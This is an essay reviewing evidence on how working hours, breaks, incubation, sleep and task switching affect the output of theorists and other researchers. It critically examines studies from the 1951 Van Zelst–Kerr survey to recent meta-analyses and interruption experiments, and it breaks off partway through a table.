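Chief executives are closer to professors in that they largely decide their own hours. For *Managing the Family Firm* (2013), Bandiera, Lemos and colleagues collected diaries from 1,114 heads of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Britain and the United States. Interviewers telephoned each executive or their assistant every day for a week and recorded every activity lasting at least fifteen minutes. The executives worked an average of 52 hours a week.

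Bandiera and colleagues found that firms whose chief executives worked ten percent longer had 3.3 percent higher productivity, measured by sales after adjusting for capital and the number of employees. That is the whole firm's output, most of which is other people's work. They also leave open whether the long hours cause the higher productivity. Long hours may help the firm, but a thriving firm may also demand more of its chief executive's time.

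One part of the study comes close to the evidence needed to tell whether longer hours produce more output. In India and Brazil, Bandiera and colleagues matched the diaries to daily rainfall and to broadcasts of popular cricket and football matches. On days with torrential rain or a big match, the gap in hours between executives from the owning family and hired professionals widened. Heavy rain changes how long people work for reasons unrelated to how the business is doing. But the researchers used the rain and the matches to study how much executives value leisure, and company accounts are too coarse to show what a firm lost on a single rainy day.

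The diaries also show that survey estimates of working hours can be inaccurate. The researchers asked the executives outside India to estimate their hours for the same week, and 26 percent answered exactly 50. No single figure accounted for more than 1.5 percent of the diary totals. When two executives' diaries differed by ten hours, their estimates differed by only about five on average. Those with the longest weeks tended to underestimate their hours, unlike the Berlin violinists, who overestimated their practice. Nearly all the evidence on scientists' hours comes from such estimates.

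### The four-day week

In 2025 Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues published the largest trials so far of a four-day week without a pay cut, covering 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six countries. According to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, employees reported less burnout, better health and more satisfaction with their own performance after six months. Gizmodo reported that the researchers also compared these employees with workers who had kept a normal schedule, and that the improvements were clearest among people whose week had shrunk by eight hours or more.

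These trials do not prove that four days produce as much as five, though people often cite them as proof. The researchers did not analyse company-wide productivity, and all the results came from employees' own reports. Employees who hoped to keep their extra day off had a reason to be positive. Equal output was the premise of the trials. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* describes the usual model as "100–80–100", meaning all of the previous performance in 80 percent of the hours for all of the pay.

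More than 90 percent of the companies kept the shorter week, which is some evidence that they had not noticed a large loss of output. But the companies had volunteered, and they had spent about eight weeks beforehand reorganising their work and cutting needless meetings. A company that drops its worst meetings and then closes on Fridays has cut its least useful hours, so its experience doesn't show that output would hold up if it cut any other eight hours. Perhaps the companies would have produced more if they had dropped the meetings and still worked Fridays.

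In 1893 William Mather cut the week at his Salford ironworks from 53 hours to 48 and judged the trial a success. Most private employers doubted his findings, and the 48-hour week did not become normal in British industry for another 25 years. Pencavel's curve suggests that both sides could have been right about their own factories, because the effect of cutting five hours depends on the starting point. On that curve, a factory loses very little output by going from 60 hours to 55, but about a ninth by going from 45 to 40.

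### The 1951 survey of scientists

The most repeated figures about scientists' hours come from a Chicago survey published in 1951. For *Some Correlates of Technical and Scientific Productivity*, Van Zelst and Kerr wrote to all 467 scientific and technical staff of the Illinois Institute of Technology and the Armour Research Foundation. In the popular version of their findings, published in Nautilus, scientists who spent 25 hours a week at work were no more productive than those who spent five.

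The original study is much weaker than this suggests. Only 194 people (42 percent) replied, 147 of them teaching staff and 47 from the foundation. They reported how many publications they had and how many inventions they were "in part responsible for". Van Zelst and Kerr combined these into one score, counting each invention as five publications because the group had about five times as many publications as inventions.

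This score covered a whole career, but the question about hours concerned an average week at the time of the survey. A sixty-year-old professor who had written fifty papers while working long hours, and now came in for fifteen hours a week, would be counted as highly productive with short hours. Van Zelst and Kerr say that the pattern remained when they held age constant, which answers part of this objection. But two people of the same age can have had very different careers, and the more successful one has probably earned more freedom to stay at home.

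The question about hours covered only time spent on campus. In answer to a separate question, people reported a median of 4.2 hours of job-related work at home per working day. Someone who spent only fifteen hours a week on campus could therefore easily have been working forty. Van Zelst and Kerr saw this problem themselves and wrote that the productive people with few campus hours probably did much of their creative work elsewhere.

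Van Zelst and Kerr's curve peaks at about 10 to 20 hours a week on campus, dips between 24 and 35, then rises a little between 45 and 55. The popular version depends on the dip, but Van Zelst and Kerr did not believe that longer hours caused it. They suspected that it came from less capable people, whom they called "pluggers", who had to be there for only about fifteen hours but stayed twice as long to look industrious. With better selection of staff, they thought, the curve would simply decline after 20 hours. They attributed the later rise to physical research that needs bulky equipment and somebody to stay with it. They offered no direct evidence that pluggers caused the dip, but if they were right, it is a selection effect, and moving a good scientist from 20 hours to 30 would not put that scientist in the dip.

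The number of people at the low end must also have been small, since half of the respondents spent more than 43.5 hours a week on campus and the rest were spread between zero and that figure. A few prolific inventors could have produced the peak at 10 to 20 hours. That peak is also hard to reconcile with another curve, in which output was highest among people with about 28 hours a week of fixed duties at a set place, such as lecturing or supervising a laboratory. Someone with those duties could hardly spend only 10 to 20 hours on campus, so the two peaks probably describe different people.

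The survey's curve for work at home is more interesting for a theorist. Output rose up to about 3.5 hours a day and then seemed to fall. This resembles the four-hour claim, but the curve has the same faults as the rest of the survey, and work at home would have included marking as well as research.

### Routine research and other research

Van Zelst and Kerr put engineers, laboratory scientists and theorists on one curve. The sociologist Lowell Hargens, in *Patterns of scientific research*, instead compared three scientific fields, paying particular attention to routine in research and its sources. Research is routine, roughly, when the researcher can predict the steps the work will need and their likely results.

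The output from an extra hour of work probably depends on how routine the work is. A munitions worker can use an extra evening to make more fuses, and a chemist with a working procedure can use it to prepare another set of compounds. A mathematician who doesn't know which method will work may spend the evening confirming that the current one doesn't, which can be useful but doesn't produce a paper.

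Mathematicians also do routine work, such as checking cases, writing up results and preparing talks, and extra hours may produce more output on these tasks in the usual way. If so, a single figure for "scientists" averages over tasks for which hours matter a lot and tasks for which they may matter little. The munitions curve would also describe a theorist's week of writing up better than it describes a week of searching for an idea.

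### Professors who publish a lot

Kwiek's surveys of European academics provide the largest comparison of hours and publications. The tenth who published the most worked an average of 6.2 hours a week more than their colleagues. They wrote almost half of all the articles, roughly eight times as many per person as the others.

Extra hours can't directly account for an eightfold gap. An extra 6.2 hours adds about an eighth to a 50-hour week. Even if all of it went into research, it would add only about 30 percent to the 20 hours a week that American professors expect to spend on research. If papers rose in proportion to research hours, as fuse output did with working hours below 49, the top tenth would then publish 1.3 times as much as the others. Most of the difference must come from elsewhere, such as ability, field, co-authors, students or the habit of splitting results into many papers.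 Small advantages can also build up over a career, and an early lead from long hours may later bring in co-authors and students.

The 6.2 hours may still have been useful. A gain of 30 percent would be very large by the standards of most advice about working habits, but the comparison can't show whether it exists because the other causes have much larger effects.

The newer surveys of American professors suggest that total working hours are the wrong thing to study, because research takes up less than half of the week. Moving five hours from meetings to research would increase research time by a quarter without lengthening the week. A professor who goes from 50 hours to 55 may spend the extra time on research or on email, and a survey that records only the total would not show the difference.

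Academics' total working hours are uncertain. Professors in the large surveys expected to work about 50 hours a week, while the diaries at Boise State came to 61. The diaries covered different people in a different month, which might explain the gap, but so might the habit of answering "fifty" that Bandiera and colleagues found among chief executives. If academics' estimates are as loosely related to their real hours as the executives' were, surveys will make any relation between hours and output harder to detect.

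### Could anyone measure this for theorists?

Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of working hours on theorists' output. The call-centre study is the best model for doing so, because it compares the same people working different hours set by someone else. Universities similarly change how much time academics have for research when they assign teaching. If a mathematics department assigned heavy and light teaching terms by rota, each mathematician's research time would vary from term to term for reasons unrelated to how the research was going.

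The effect of longer hours is hard to measure in theoretical research because theorists produce few results. Suppose that a theorist publishes two papers a year on average, that the number varies from year to year as purely random events would, and that ten percent more research time yields ten percent more papers. A study would then need about 800 theorist-years on the longer hours and 800 on the shorter to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in output by the usual statistical standard. With a hundred theorists on each schedule, that would take eight years. By comparison, the 332 call-centre agents studied by Collewet and Sauermann handled well over a million calls in sixteen months.

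The real requirement would be higher, because a paper often appears years after the work, when its author has been through several heavy and light terms. Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting smaller units of output, such as lemmas proved or approaches ruled out, but they would first have to persuade other theorists that these were worth counting.

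## Does setting a problem aside help to solve it?

Henri Poincaré believed that a mathematician's mind keeps working on a problem after the mathematician has stopped. Psychologists use the term "incubation" for setting an unsolved problem aside and returning to it later. If this produces more solutions than working straight through, they call the gain an incubation effect. Laboratory experiments show a small incubation effect on short puzzles, but for problems that take months or years there is little evidence beyond mathematicians' recollections.

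### Poincaré and the omnibus

In *L'Invention Mathématique*, Poincaré describes how he discovered a class of functions he called Fuchsian. For fifteen days he tried to prove that no such functions could exist. He sat at his table for an hour or two each day and tried many combinations without success. One evening he drank black coffee, which he didn't usually do, and could not sleep. By morning he had shown that some of the functions did exist.

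He then built series to represent the functions, deliberately and without difficulty, and left on a geological excursion, where he forgot about mathematics. As he put his foot on the step of an omnibus, he realised that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He went on with his conversation and checked the idea when he got home. Later he worked on some questions in arithmetic, with little success, and went off to the seaside in disgust. While walking on the bluff, he saw that non-Euclidean geometry applied to these questions too. This led him to work systematically on all the remaining functions, but he could not resolve one difficulty. He went away to do his military service, and the answer came to him as he was walking down a street.

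These episodes are weaker evidence for incubation than their fame suggests. The coffee episode came in the middle of the effort, without a break. The omnibus idea followed a break, but Poincaré doesn't say that he had been stuck before it. The seaside and street episodes are the only ones in which he stopped because of a failure, or in the middle of one, and then made progress. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, also points out that Poincaré described the events nearly thirty years later, although he was still an active mathematician and could have used recent ones. Other famous stories of this kind have turned out to be false, including the chemist Kekulé's discovery of the benzene ring in a dream, which Littlewood repeats as fact.

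Even if Poincaré remembered events perfectly, he could not have known whether he would have found the answers sooner by staying at his desk. Someone who works four hours a day is awake for about another twelve, so if ideas can come at any time, many will come on walks and journeys whether or not the break helped.

Poincaré thought a break was fruitful only after days of effort that seemed to have failed, and only if more conscious work followed. The later work was necessary partly because sudden ideas sometimes felt certain but were wrong. He noticed this especially with ideas that came to him in bed when he was half asleep.

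### Stages and questionnaires

In *The Art of Thought* (1926), the English social psychologist Graham Wallas turned Poincaré's account into four stages: preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. He also described intimation, the feeling that an answer is about to arrive. As Gilhooly explains, Wallas thought that a person who noticed this feeling should drop any distracting activity and let the idea come.

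Littlewood used the same four stages. He thought that incubation could last several years and that illumination almost always came when the mind was relaxed and lightly occupied. He once struggled for two months to prove a result, and the device that worked came to him as he was walking up a Swiss mountain, fully occupied by the climb. The device was so odd that he couldn't grasp the resulting proof as a whole. But he also passed on Newton's advice to keep a problem constantly in mind during intervals of other work, which is hard to reconcile with forgetting about it.

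Several things could explain his remark that ideas came on Mondays once he took Sundays off. He may have been rested, or his mind may have worked on the problem over the weekend. He was also taking the rest of the day off whenever he had a decent idea, which gave him a new reason to come up with ideas or to judge them decent. Nobody can choose between these explanations without a record of how often ideas had come on Mondays before.

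The French mathematician Edmond Maillet was one of several people who surveyed mathematicians around 1900. He asked whether they had ever solved problems in dreams. Hadamard, another French mathematician, who wrote a book on mathematical invention in the 1940s, reports that most of the 69 people who answered had never dreamed about mathematics or had dreamed something absurd. Five had dreamed of quite naive arguments. The one good case came from the American mathematician Leonard Dickson. His mother and her sister, who were rivals in geometry at school, had spent an evening on a problem without solving it. That night his mother dreamed the solution and spoke it aloud while her sister took notes. In class the next morning, her sister had the answer but Dickson's mother did not.

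The journal *L'Enseignement Mathématique* then sent out a questionnaire of just over 30 questions, prepared with the help of two psychologists from Geneva, Édouard Claparède and Théodore Flournoy. One question was whether respondents habitually abandoned a problem for a while and resumed it later. The results were published as a book. Its second edition, reviewed by Archibald (1915), also contained a note by Poincaré on mathematical invention. Poincaré wrote that most respondents confirmed his conclusions.

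Hadamard thought much less of the answers, because most came from people whose names had been forgotten. He could find only one or two significant respondents, such as the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, while leading mathematicians such as Émile Picard and Paul Painlevé had not replied. He also complained that the questionnaire had questions about how mathematicians had succeeded but none about how they had failed. This omission is the more serious fault, because a mathematician who puts ten problems aside and later solves one can report that one as an example of incubation, while the other nine go unrecorded.

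Hadamard nevertheless often put problems aside and always recommended it to beginners. A noise once woke him abruptly, and he immediately had a solution he had long sought, in a direction quite different from those he had tried. He distinguished this from a dream because the answer came as he woke.

### The standard experiment

Kaplan and Davidson (1989), in *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects*, define incubation as an interruption that later appears to have helped. With that definition, incubation never fails. Experimenters avoid the difficulty by deciding in advance who will take a break:

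1. Everyone starts work on the same problem for a fixed time, say ten minutes.
2. Half of them, chosen at random, stop and do something else for a fixed time.
3. They return to the problem for another ten minutes.
4. The control group works on the problem for twenty minutes without a break.
5. The experimenter compares how many people in each group solved it, or how many good ideas they had.

Both groups spend twenty minutes on the problem, so any difference comes from the break, not extra work. The group with the break finishes later, which is no problem in a laboratory but may matter to someone with a deadline.

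Some of the problems have a single answer. A common type gives three words, such as "cottage", "blue" and "mouse", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). Other tasks, which psychologists call divergent, have many possible answers. One example is listing unusual uses for a brick.

Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found that people who took a break from a problem scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations higher (Cohen's *d*) than people who worked straight through. A random person who took a break would do better than a random person who didn't about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if breaks made no difference. An effect of this size would raise the share of people who solve a problem from 50 percent to about 61 percent, or from 20 percent to about 29 percent on a harder problem.

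Sio and Ormerod also looked at when breaks help most:

| Feature of the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Type of problem | Divergent tasks gained more than word puzzles or visual puzzles with a single answer |
| Work before the break | Longer preparation went with a larger effect |
| Demanding activity during the break | Smaller effect |
| Easy activity compared with rest | Easy activity gave the larger effect on word puzzles |

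The result for preparation agrees with Poincaré. The result for type of problem is less encouraging for theorists, since finding a proof is more like finding the word "cheese" than like listing uses for a brick. Looking for possible approaches is closer to the brick task, so a theorist may gain more from a break at that stage.

A newer analysis of 52 studies, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives a higher average of 0.39, with a plausible range from 0.25 to 0.53. Unlike the earlier analysis, it found that the difficulty of the activity during the break made no clear difference. The advice to fill breaks with something easy is therefore less well supported than the advice to take them. Individual experiments still disagree. For example, *Some Effects of Sex and Culture on Creativity, No Effect of Incubation* (Kazemian, Borhani and colleagues,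 2024) reports no benefit from breaks.

Both averages could be too high. Detecting an effect of 0.29 with 80 percent reliability takes about 190 people in each group, and most psychology laboratories have tested far fewer. Small studies tend to detect only effects that look large, and researchers are more likely to publish those. Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024) later found signs of this publication bias in *The impact of creativity training on creative performance*, which analysed 169 studies, and criticised earlier reviewers for overlooking it. After they corrected for it, the average effect fell from 0.53 to about 0.3, according to an online summary of the paper. The bias in incubation research may be smaller or larger, but if its average shrank in the same proportion, 0.29 would become about 0.17, and the person who took the break would do better 55 times in 100.

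### Why a break might help

Poincaré thought that setting a problem aside helps because the mind keeps working on it unconsciously. He compared ideas to hooked atoms hanging on a wall. Conscious effort sets some of them moving, and they keep colliding after the effort stops, until a few hook together. He thought that a sense of mathematical beauty then determines which combinations reach consciousness. Modern versions of this explanation describe activity spreading from one idea to related ones in memory, rather than atoms colliding.

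A simpler explanation is that people forget a wrong approach. Someone who is stuck tends to keep trying variations on a method that can't work, and after a break that method comes to mind less readily. People may also be less tired. Poincaré considered this and thought it less likely than unconscious work, though he gave no real argument against it.

Breaks also expose people to chance cues. Littlewood tells a good story of this kind about the mathematician Marcel Riesz, who could prove a whole collection of theorems if he could only prove one special case. The case concerned a well-behaved function *f* = *u* + *iv* on a disc, with *f* = 0 at the centre. Riesz needed to show that, around the edge of the disc, the integral of *v*⁴ is at most some fixed multiple of the integral of *u*⁴. Everyone in the field was used to working with |*f*|⁴. One day when he had to give an examination, Riesz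 was playing with *f*⁴ instead. Its integral around the edge is zero, and the real part of that fact gives:

∫*v*⁴ = −∫*u*⁴ + 6∫*u*²*v*²

By a standard inequality, which Riesz applied by habit, ∫*u*²*v*² is at most √(∫*u*⁴ · ∫*v*⁴). So ∫*v*⁴ is at most 6√(∫*u*⁴ · ∫*v*⁴), and squaring and cancelling shows that ∫*v*⁴ is at most 36∫*u*⁴. The proof takes a few lines once someone thinks of using *f*⁴. Riesz's unconscious may have helped, but it isn't needed to explain how he found the proof.

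The last explanation is that people keep working on the problem consciously and then forget that they did. Kaplan and Davidson quote J. E. Teeple, a scientist who answered a survey on creative thinking in 1931. He used to have revelations while reading detective stories on trains. Once he checked the time and found that he had spent almost 45 minutes on a single page without taking any of it in.

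Gilhooly describes several experiments that help to separate these explanations. In one, Steven Smith gave people word problems with either helpful or misleading cues. Those who failed took breaks of different lengths, then tried to remember the cues and solve the problems. People given misleading cues were more likely to solve the problems if they had forgotten the cues, and longer breaks led to more forgetting. This is fairly direct evidence for the forgetting explanation.

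In another experiment, Segal gave people a geometry puzzle and let them work until they felt stuck. They had to find the total area of a square and a parallelogram laid over it. The puzzle becomes easy when the solver sees that the same lines also form two right-angled triangles, which slide together into a rectangle. Segal then gave people a break of either 4 or 12 minutes, with a crossword or some newspapers. The break helped, but neither its length nor the activity made a significant difference. Segal concluded that people only need to take their attention off the problem for a moment.

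Gilhooly's own experiments point more towards unconscious work. He and his colleagues gave people the instructions for a creative task, then had them do another activity before starting it, so they had not had time to get fixed on a wrong approach or tired of the task. They still did better than people who had no break and people who took the break after working for a while. They also did the other activity as well as people who had no creative task to think about, so there was no sign that they were consciously working on the creative task during the break.

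Another experiment gave people a verbal or spatial creative task, with a break spent either solving anagrams or mentally rotating shapes. If a break helps people by letting them forget, an activity similar to the task should help more, because it interferes more with what they remember. If a break helps because people keep working on the problem unconsciously, a similar activity should interfere with that work. Rotating shapes helped more with the verbal task and anagrams helped more with the spatial one, which favours the unconscious work explanation.

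Gilhooly regards unconscious work as the best explanation for why these immediate breaks help. He also cites a meta-analysis of 92 studies, which found that people made better decisions after a distraction than after deliberate thought or no break. But in 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 people, found no such advantage, and argued that the earlier positive results came from small samples.

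Results from immediate breaks also apply poorly to someone who has been stuck for a month. That person has had plenty of time to become fixed on a wrong approach, so Smith's experiment is closer to their situation. Covert conscious work is also harder to rule out in their case. A volunteer who has to rotate shapes for ten minutes has little chance to think about bricks, but a mathematician on a long walk or a train can easily return to a problem many times.

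### Mind wandering

If unconscious or half-conscious thought helps, the best break might be one that lets the mind wander. An influential experiment published by Benjamin Baird and colleagues in 2012 seemed to show this. People listed unusual uses for everyday objects, then did a demanding memory task, did an easy task, rested, or continued without a break. When everyone tried the same objects again, the easy-task group improved most. This group also reported more mind wandering than the demanding-task group. Explicit thoughts about the problem during the break did not predict who did well.

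Later researchers have mostly failed to find the effect. Smeekens and Kane (2016), in several experiments, and Steindorf and colleagues (2021) found no relation between mind wandering during the break and creativity afterwards. Murray, Liang and colleagues, in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, ran two studies with 443 people in total and found no evidence that mind wandering helped. Like Baird, they used an easy and a demanding task to change how much people's minds wandered, but they interrupted people about once a minute to ask what they were thinking about, while Baird had asked only once, at the end.

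Smeekens and Kane's first study differed from Baird's. Participants knew they would have to list uses for a brick, but they spent fifteen minutes on the other task before their first attempt. Baird's participants had tried the creative task before the break, as someone who is stuck on a problem has. Smeekens and Kane included a first attempt before the break in the experiment closest to Baird's, and still found no effect.

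Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, tested 85 people on listing uses for objects and solving three-word puzzles. Mind wandering had no significant effect on the first task. On the puzzles, people who noticed their minds wandering did better on easy items they had seen before, and those who didn't notice did worse on new items of moderate difficulty. These two results could be due to chance, since the study compared so many combinations of item and type of mind wandering. People did list more uses after the break, but the study had no group that worked without one, so practice could explain the gain.

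Breaks may help even if mind wandering doesn't. Someone who forgets a bad approach while concentrating on a crossword has benefited from the break without any daydreaming. But a theorist has little reason to choose a dull activity in the hope of better ideas.

### Sleep

Maillet's survey did not support the idea that people solve problems in dreams, but modern experiments have found evidence that sleep can help. In 2004 Ullrich Wagner, Jan Born and colleagues trained people to turn one string of digits into another, step by step. The task had a hidden shortcut, because the second answer in each string was always the same as the last. After eight hours of sleep, 59 percent of people found the shortcut, compared with 23 percent after eight hours awake.

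Célia Lacaux, Delphine Oudiette and colleagues used the same task in 2021 with a twenty-minute rest. Of those who spent at least 15 seconds in the lightest stage of sleep, 83 percent found the shortcut, compared with 30 percent of those who stayed awake and 14 percent of those who slept more deeply. In 2025 Anika Löwe, Nicolas Schuck and colleagues found a different pattern with a visual task that also had a hidden rule. Deeper sleepers did best, with 86 percent finding the rule, and light sleepers did only slightly better than those who stayed awake. The researchers did not assign volunteers to a stage of sleep in either experiment, and some of the groups were small, so neither result gives a theorist good reason to plan naps.

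These tasks test whether people notice a regularity in something they have done many times. The evidence is mixed for puzzles that people are stuck on. In 2018 Monika Schönauer, Svenja Brodt and colleagues found that sleep did not help people solve classic insight problems or work out how magic tricks were done. In a separate paper the same year, Brodt and colleagues concluded that a break helped but that sleeping during it gave no further benefit.

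In a 2019 study by Kristin Sanders, Mark Beeman and colleagues, people tried puzzles in the evening while each puzzle's own sound played in the background. As they slept, a device played the sounds of half of the puzzles they had failed to solve. In the morning they solved 32 percent of those puzzles and 21 percent of the other unsolved ones. Because the same people attempted both sets after the same night, better rest cannot explain the difference. The sounds seem to have made the sleeping brain return to particular problems. This result is the best experimental support for something like Poincaré's unconscious work.

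In 2026 Karen Konkoly, Ken Paller and colleagues tried playing such sounds while people were dreaming. Many of the twenty volunteers had experience of lucid dreams, in which the dreamer knows that it is a dream. The volunteers later solved 42 percent of the puzzles that had appeared in their dreams, compared with 17 percent of the rest. The gap is large, but the experimenters could only encourage a dream about a given puzzle, so people may have dreamed more about the puzzles that interested them most or that they were closest to solving.

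### Physicists and writers

The best evidence from working researchers comes from diaries. Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019), in *When the Muses Strike*, emailed a survey every night to theoretical physicists and professional writers. The first study followed 45 physicists and 53 writers for two weeks, and the second 27 physicists and 60 writers for one week. Each night, participants described their most important creative idea of the day, if any, and what they had been doing and thinking about when it came. Several months later, they rated the same ideas again.

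Gable and colleagues counted an idea as the product of mind wandering only if the person had been doing something other than work and thinking about something unrelated to the idea. About one in five ideas met this definition. People rated these ideas about as creative and important as the others, but they more often felt like an "aha" moment.

In the first study, physicists had 81 percent of their ideas while pursuing the project or doing other work, and in the second they had 88 percent. If they worked for half of their waking hours, an hour of work produced about four times as many of these ideas as an hour off in the first study, and about seven times as many in the second. Time off still mattered, but physicists would not get more ideas simply by working less.

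A larger share of ideas came during mind wandering when people were stuck. In the first study, the share was 26 percent for stalled projects and 14 percent for projects that were going steadily. In the second, the figures were 20 and 9 percent. Incubation would explain this difference, but so would stuck people spending more of their time away from the problem, which seems likely. Even for stalled projects, more than 70 percent of the ideas came on task. The diaries don't count the breaks that produced no ideas, so they can't show how likely a break is to work.

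In 2018, Linda Ovington and colleagues published an online survey of a much larger group, more than a thousand people. About four in five said they had sudden insights, and the places they mentioned included bed, work and the shower. But the respondents were members of the public rather than theorists, and they answered from memory. An idea in the shower is easier to remember than one at a desk, so such surveys tend to exaggerate how many ideas come there.

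### From minutes to years

The puzzles in these experiments have short answers, and the solver already knows everything needed to find them. Someone stuck on "cottage, blue, mouse" only needs to think of cheese. A research problem sometimes contains a step like this, as Riesz's did, but often it doesn't. In Tao's storyline of a major problem, the mathematician needs a counterexample that nobody has found and then methods from another field that take a long time to adapt. A break can't supply these. Poincaré said that unconscious work never produces the result of a long calculation, only a starting point for one. Gilhooly accepts that his account fits small problems best and needs more work before it applies to large ones in real life.

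The experiments also don't test the choice that a theorist faces. Theorists already take breaks from a problem every night and weekend, and have to decide whether to add a longer one, of weeks or months. Segal found no difference between breaks of 4 and 12 minutes, but this is very weak evidence about whether a summer away would help more than a weekend.

Breaks longer than those studied in the laboratory should bring more chance cues, because over several months a theorist reads papers, hears talks and teaches courses, any of which could contain the missing method. But a theorist also forgets more in that time, including things that were useful. Littlewood found that when he tried to learn mathematics outside his own interests, he had to start again after any break, but he thought the subconscious was always working on a problem he cared about. Good notes would reduce how much a theorist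 forgets, though rereading them might also bring back the wrong approach.

Theorists could test the effect of breaks on their own work. Whenever they got stuck, they could toss a coin to decide whether to continue or leave the problem for a week, then record whether they had got past the difficulty after the same number of further hours of work. If a break raised the chance from 20 to 29 percent, as the laboratory average would imply, they would need about 360 impasses with a break and 360 without to detect the difference reliably. Thirty theorists who got stuck once a fortnight would have enough in a year. The breaks would be hard to enforce, because people sometimes think about a problem they are supposed to be leaving alone.

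Until somebody does this, the case for a long break depends largely on how much research time is lost. Poincaré lost little by leaving his last difficulty alone during his military service, since he had to go anyway. A theorist with only one problem loses a month of research by setting it aside for a month, which is a lot to give up for an effect that may be small. Having a second problem to work on makes the loss much smaller.

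## What does switching between projects cost?

A second project gives a theorist something to do while the first is set aside. But moving between them has a switching cost, the time or quality people lose when they shift attention from one task to another. Most research on this loss covers minutes or hours. Over weeks, a second project also delays the first, and would even if switching took no effort.

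### Attention residue

When people switch tasks, part of their attention often stays on the previous one. Sophie Leroy, a management researcher at the University of Washington, calls this "attention residue" and tested it in two experiments in *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (2009).

*The surprising benefits of time pressure at work* (Jarrett, 2009) describes Leroy's first experiment, in which 84 undergraduates worked on a word task. Some had a version they could finish, and the others had an impossible one. Leroy put half of the students under time pressure by telling them that other people had struggled to succeed in the five minutes available. The students then had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Some of these words came from the first task. People recognise a word faster when it is already on their minds, so fast answers to those words were a sign of residue.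 Finally, the students appraised job applicants' CVs.

Students who had finished the word task under time pressure showed less residue than those who had not finished it or had finished it without pressure. In the second experiment, with 78 undergraduates, those who had finished under pressure also did best at appraising the CVs. They were the most confident that they had fully completed the word task, and Leroy thinks this sense of closure frees a person's attention.

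People often cite this work as a reason to finish one thing before starting another, but finishing was not enough without the time pressure. The groups were also small, with 21 students in each if Leroy divided the 84 equally among the four conditions. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more. More importantly, all the students switched tasks. Leroy compared different ways of leaving the first task, so her results don't measure how much a theorist would lose by switching projects instead of staying with one.

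Theorists rarely finish a proof in one sitting, so most of their switches leave a task unfinished. In *Attention Residue*, Leroy says that performance is especially likely to suffer when the next task is demanding. Switching from one proof to another should therefore hurt performance more than switching from a proof to email. But continuing to think about the earlier task may help with that task. A mathematician who keeps thinking about a lemma during a committee meeting contributes less to the meeting, but is following Newton's advice to keep a problem constantly in mind. Leroy's second experiment measured performance only on the later task, so it could not have detected any progress on the earlier one. In UW Bothell's *Fresh insights into workplace interruptions*, she accepts that switching can help creativity under "very specific conditions".

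Leroy and Theresa Glomb later ran four studies of interruptions for *Tasks Interrupted* (2018). They found that people did worse on the interrupting task when they expected to be rushed on returning to their own work. This didn't happen if people first made a "ready-to-resume" plan, noting where they stopped, where to start again and what difficulties remained. Leroy told the University of Washington that even a minute is enough to make one.

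### The 23-minute figure

Gloria Mark, who studies office work at the University of California, Irvine, said in an interview with Gallup that office workers her team followed took an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to an interrupted piece of work. They usually did about two other tasks in the meantime. Popular articles on productivity often cite this figure as the time people need to refocus after an interruption, but it measures how long the workers were away from the interrupted work.

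Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) report very similar results in more detail in *No Task Left Behind?*. They observed 24 managers, financial analysts and software developers at an outsourcing company for about three days each, timing everything to the second. They grouped phone calls, emails and documents into "working spheres", which are roughly projects. On average, people spent 11 minutes on one sphere before they switched or something interrupted them. They resumed 77 percent of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds.

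This average is a poor guide to a typical interruption. The standard deviation was 55 minutes, and because an absence can't be shorter than zero minutes, many must have been short and a few very long. Also, if refocusing took 23 minutes, people who switched every 11 minutes would never have been focused.

The workers did report problems. One said he often forgot what he had been testing and tested the same thing again. But Mark and her colleagues did not measure how long it took people to work out where they had left off, so the study gives no figure that could replace the popular one.

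### Interruptions in the laboratory

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) measured working time in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*. They asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager who has just returned from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of twelve emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question, either about personnel or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. The times in the table exclude time spent on the supervisor's questions.

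| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (scale of 1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People worked about a tenth faster when the supervisor kept interrupting them, partly because they wrote less. They didn't make more mistakes. Mark and colleagues think people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose, and become more stressed as a result. Questions on the same topic were as disruptive as unrelated ones, although the office workers had said interruptions about their current work were helpful.

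*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports instead that interruptions increased working time and had no effect on stress. The two results may differ because the tasks were different. Someone answering routine emails can hurry, and can find their place again by looking at the screen.

Interruptions do more damage to tasks that require people to hold several things in mind, and these tasks are closer to theoretical research. In *Interruptions in the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2003), people solved a puzzle by planning a sequence of moves and then carrying it out. Those interrupted with simple reasoning problems while carrying out the plan did worse than those who worked continuously. Earlier experiments on reading had found that interruptions did not stop people from recognising or recalling what a text said. Foroughi, Werner and colleagues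 (2015) found that interruptions did harm performance on questions that required readers to connect information from different parts of the text, as a theorist must when reading a proof. However, these tasks last minutes, and nobody appears to have measured how much an interruption sets back someone who is two hours into a proof.

### Meetings and unbroken blocks

*Planning for Interruptions* (Growney, 1981) describes the "amazing delaying power" of interruptions that come too often. As a simple model, suppose that interruptions come at random, on average once per hour of work, and that each one forces the theorist to restart any step of an argument not yet written down. A step that needs *t* unbroken hours will then take an average of *e*ᵗ − 1 hours of work, where *e* is about 2.718.

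| Unbroken time the step needs | Average working time it takes |
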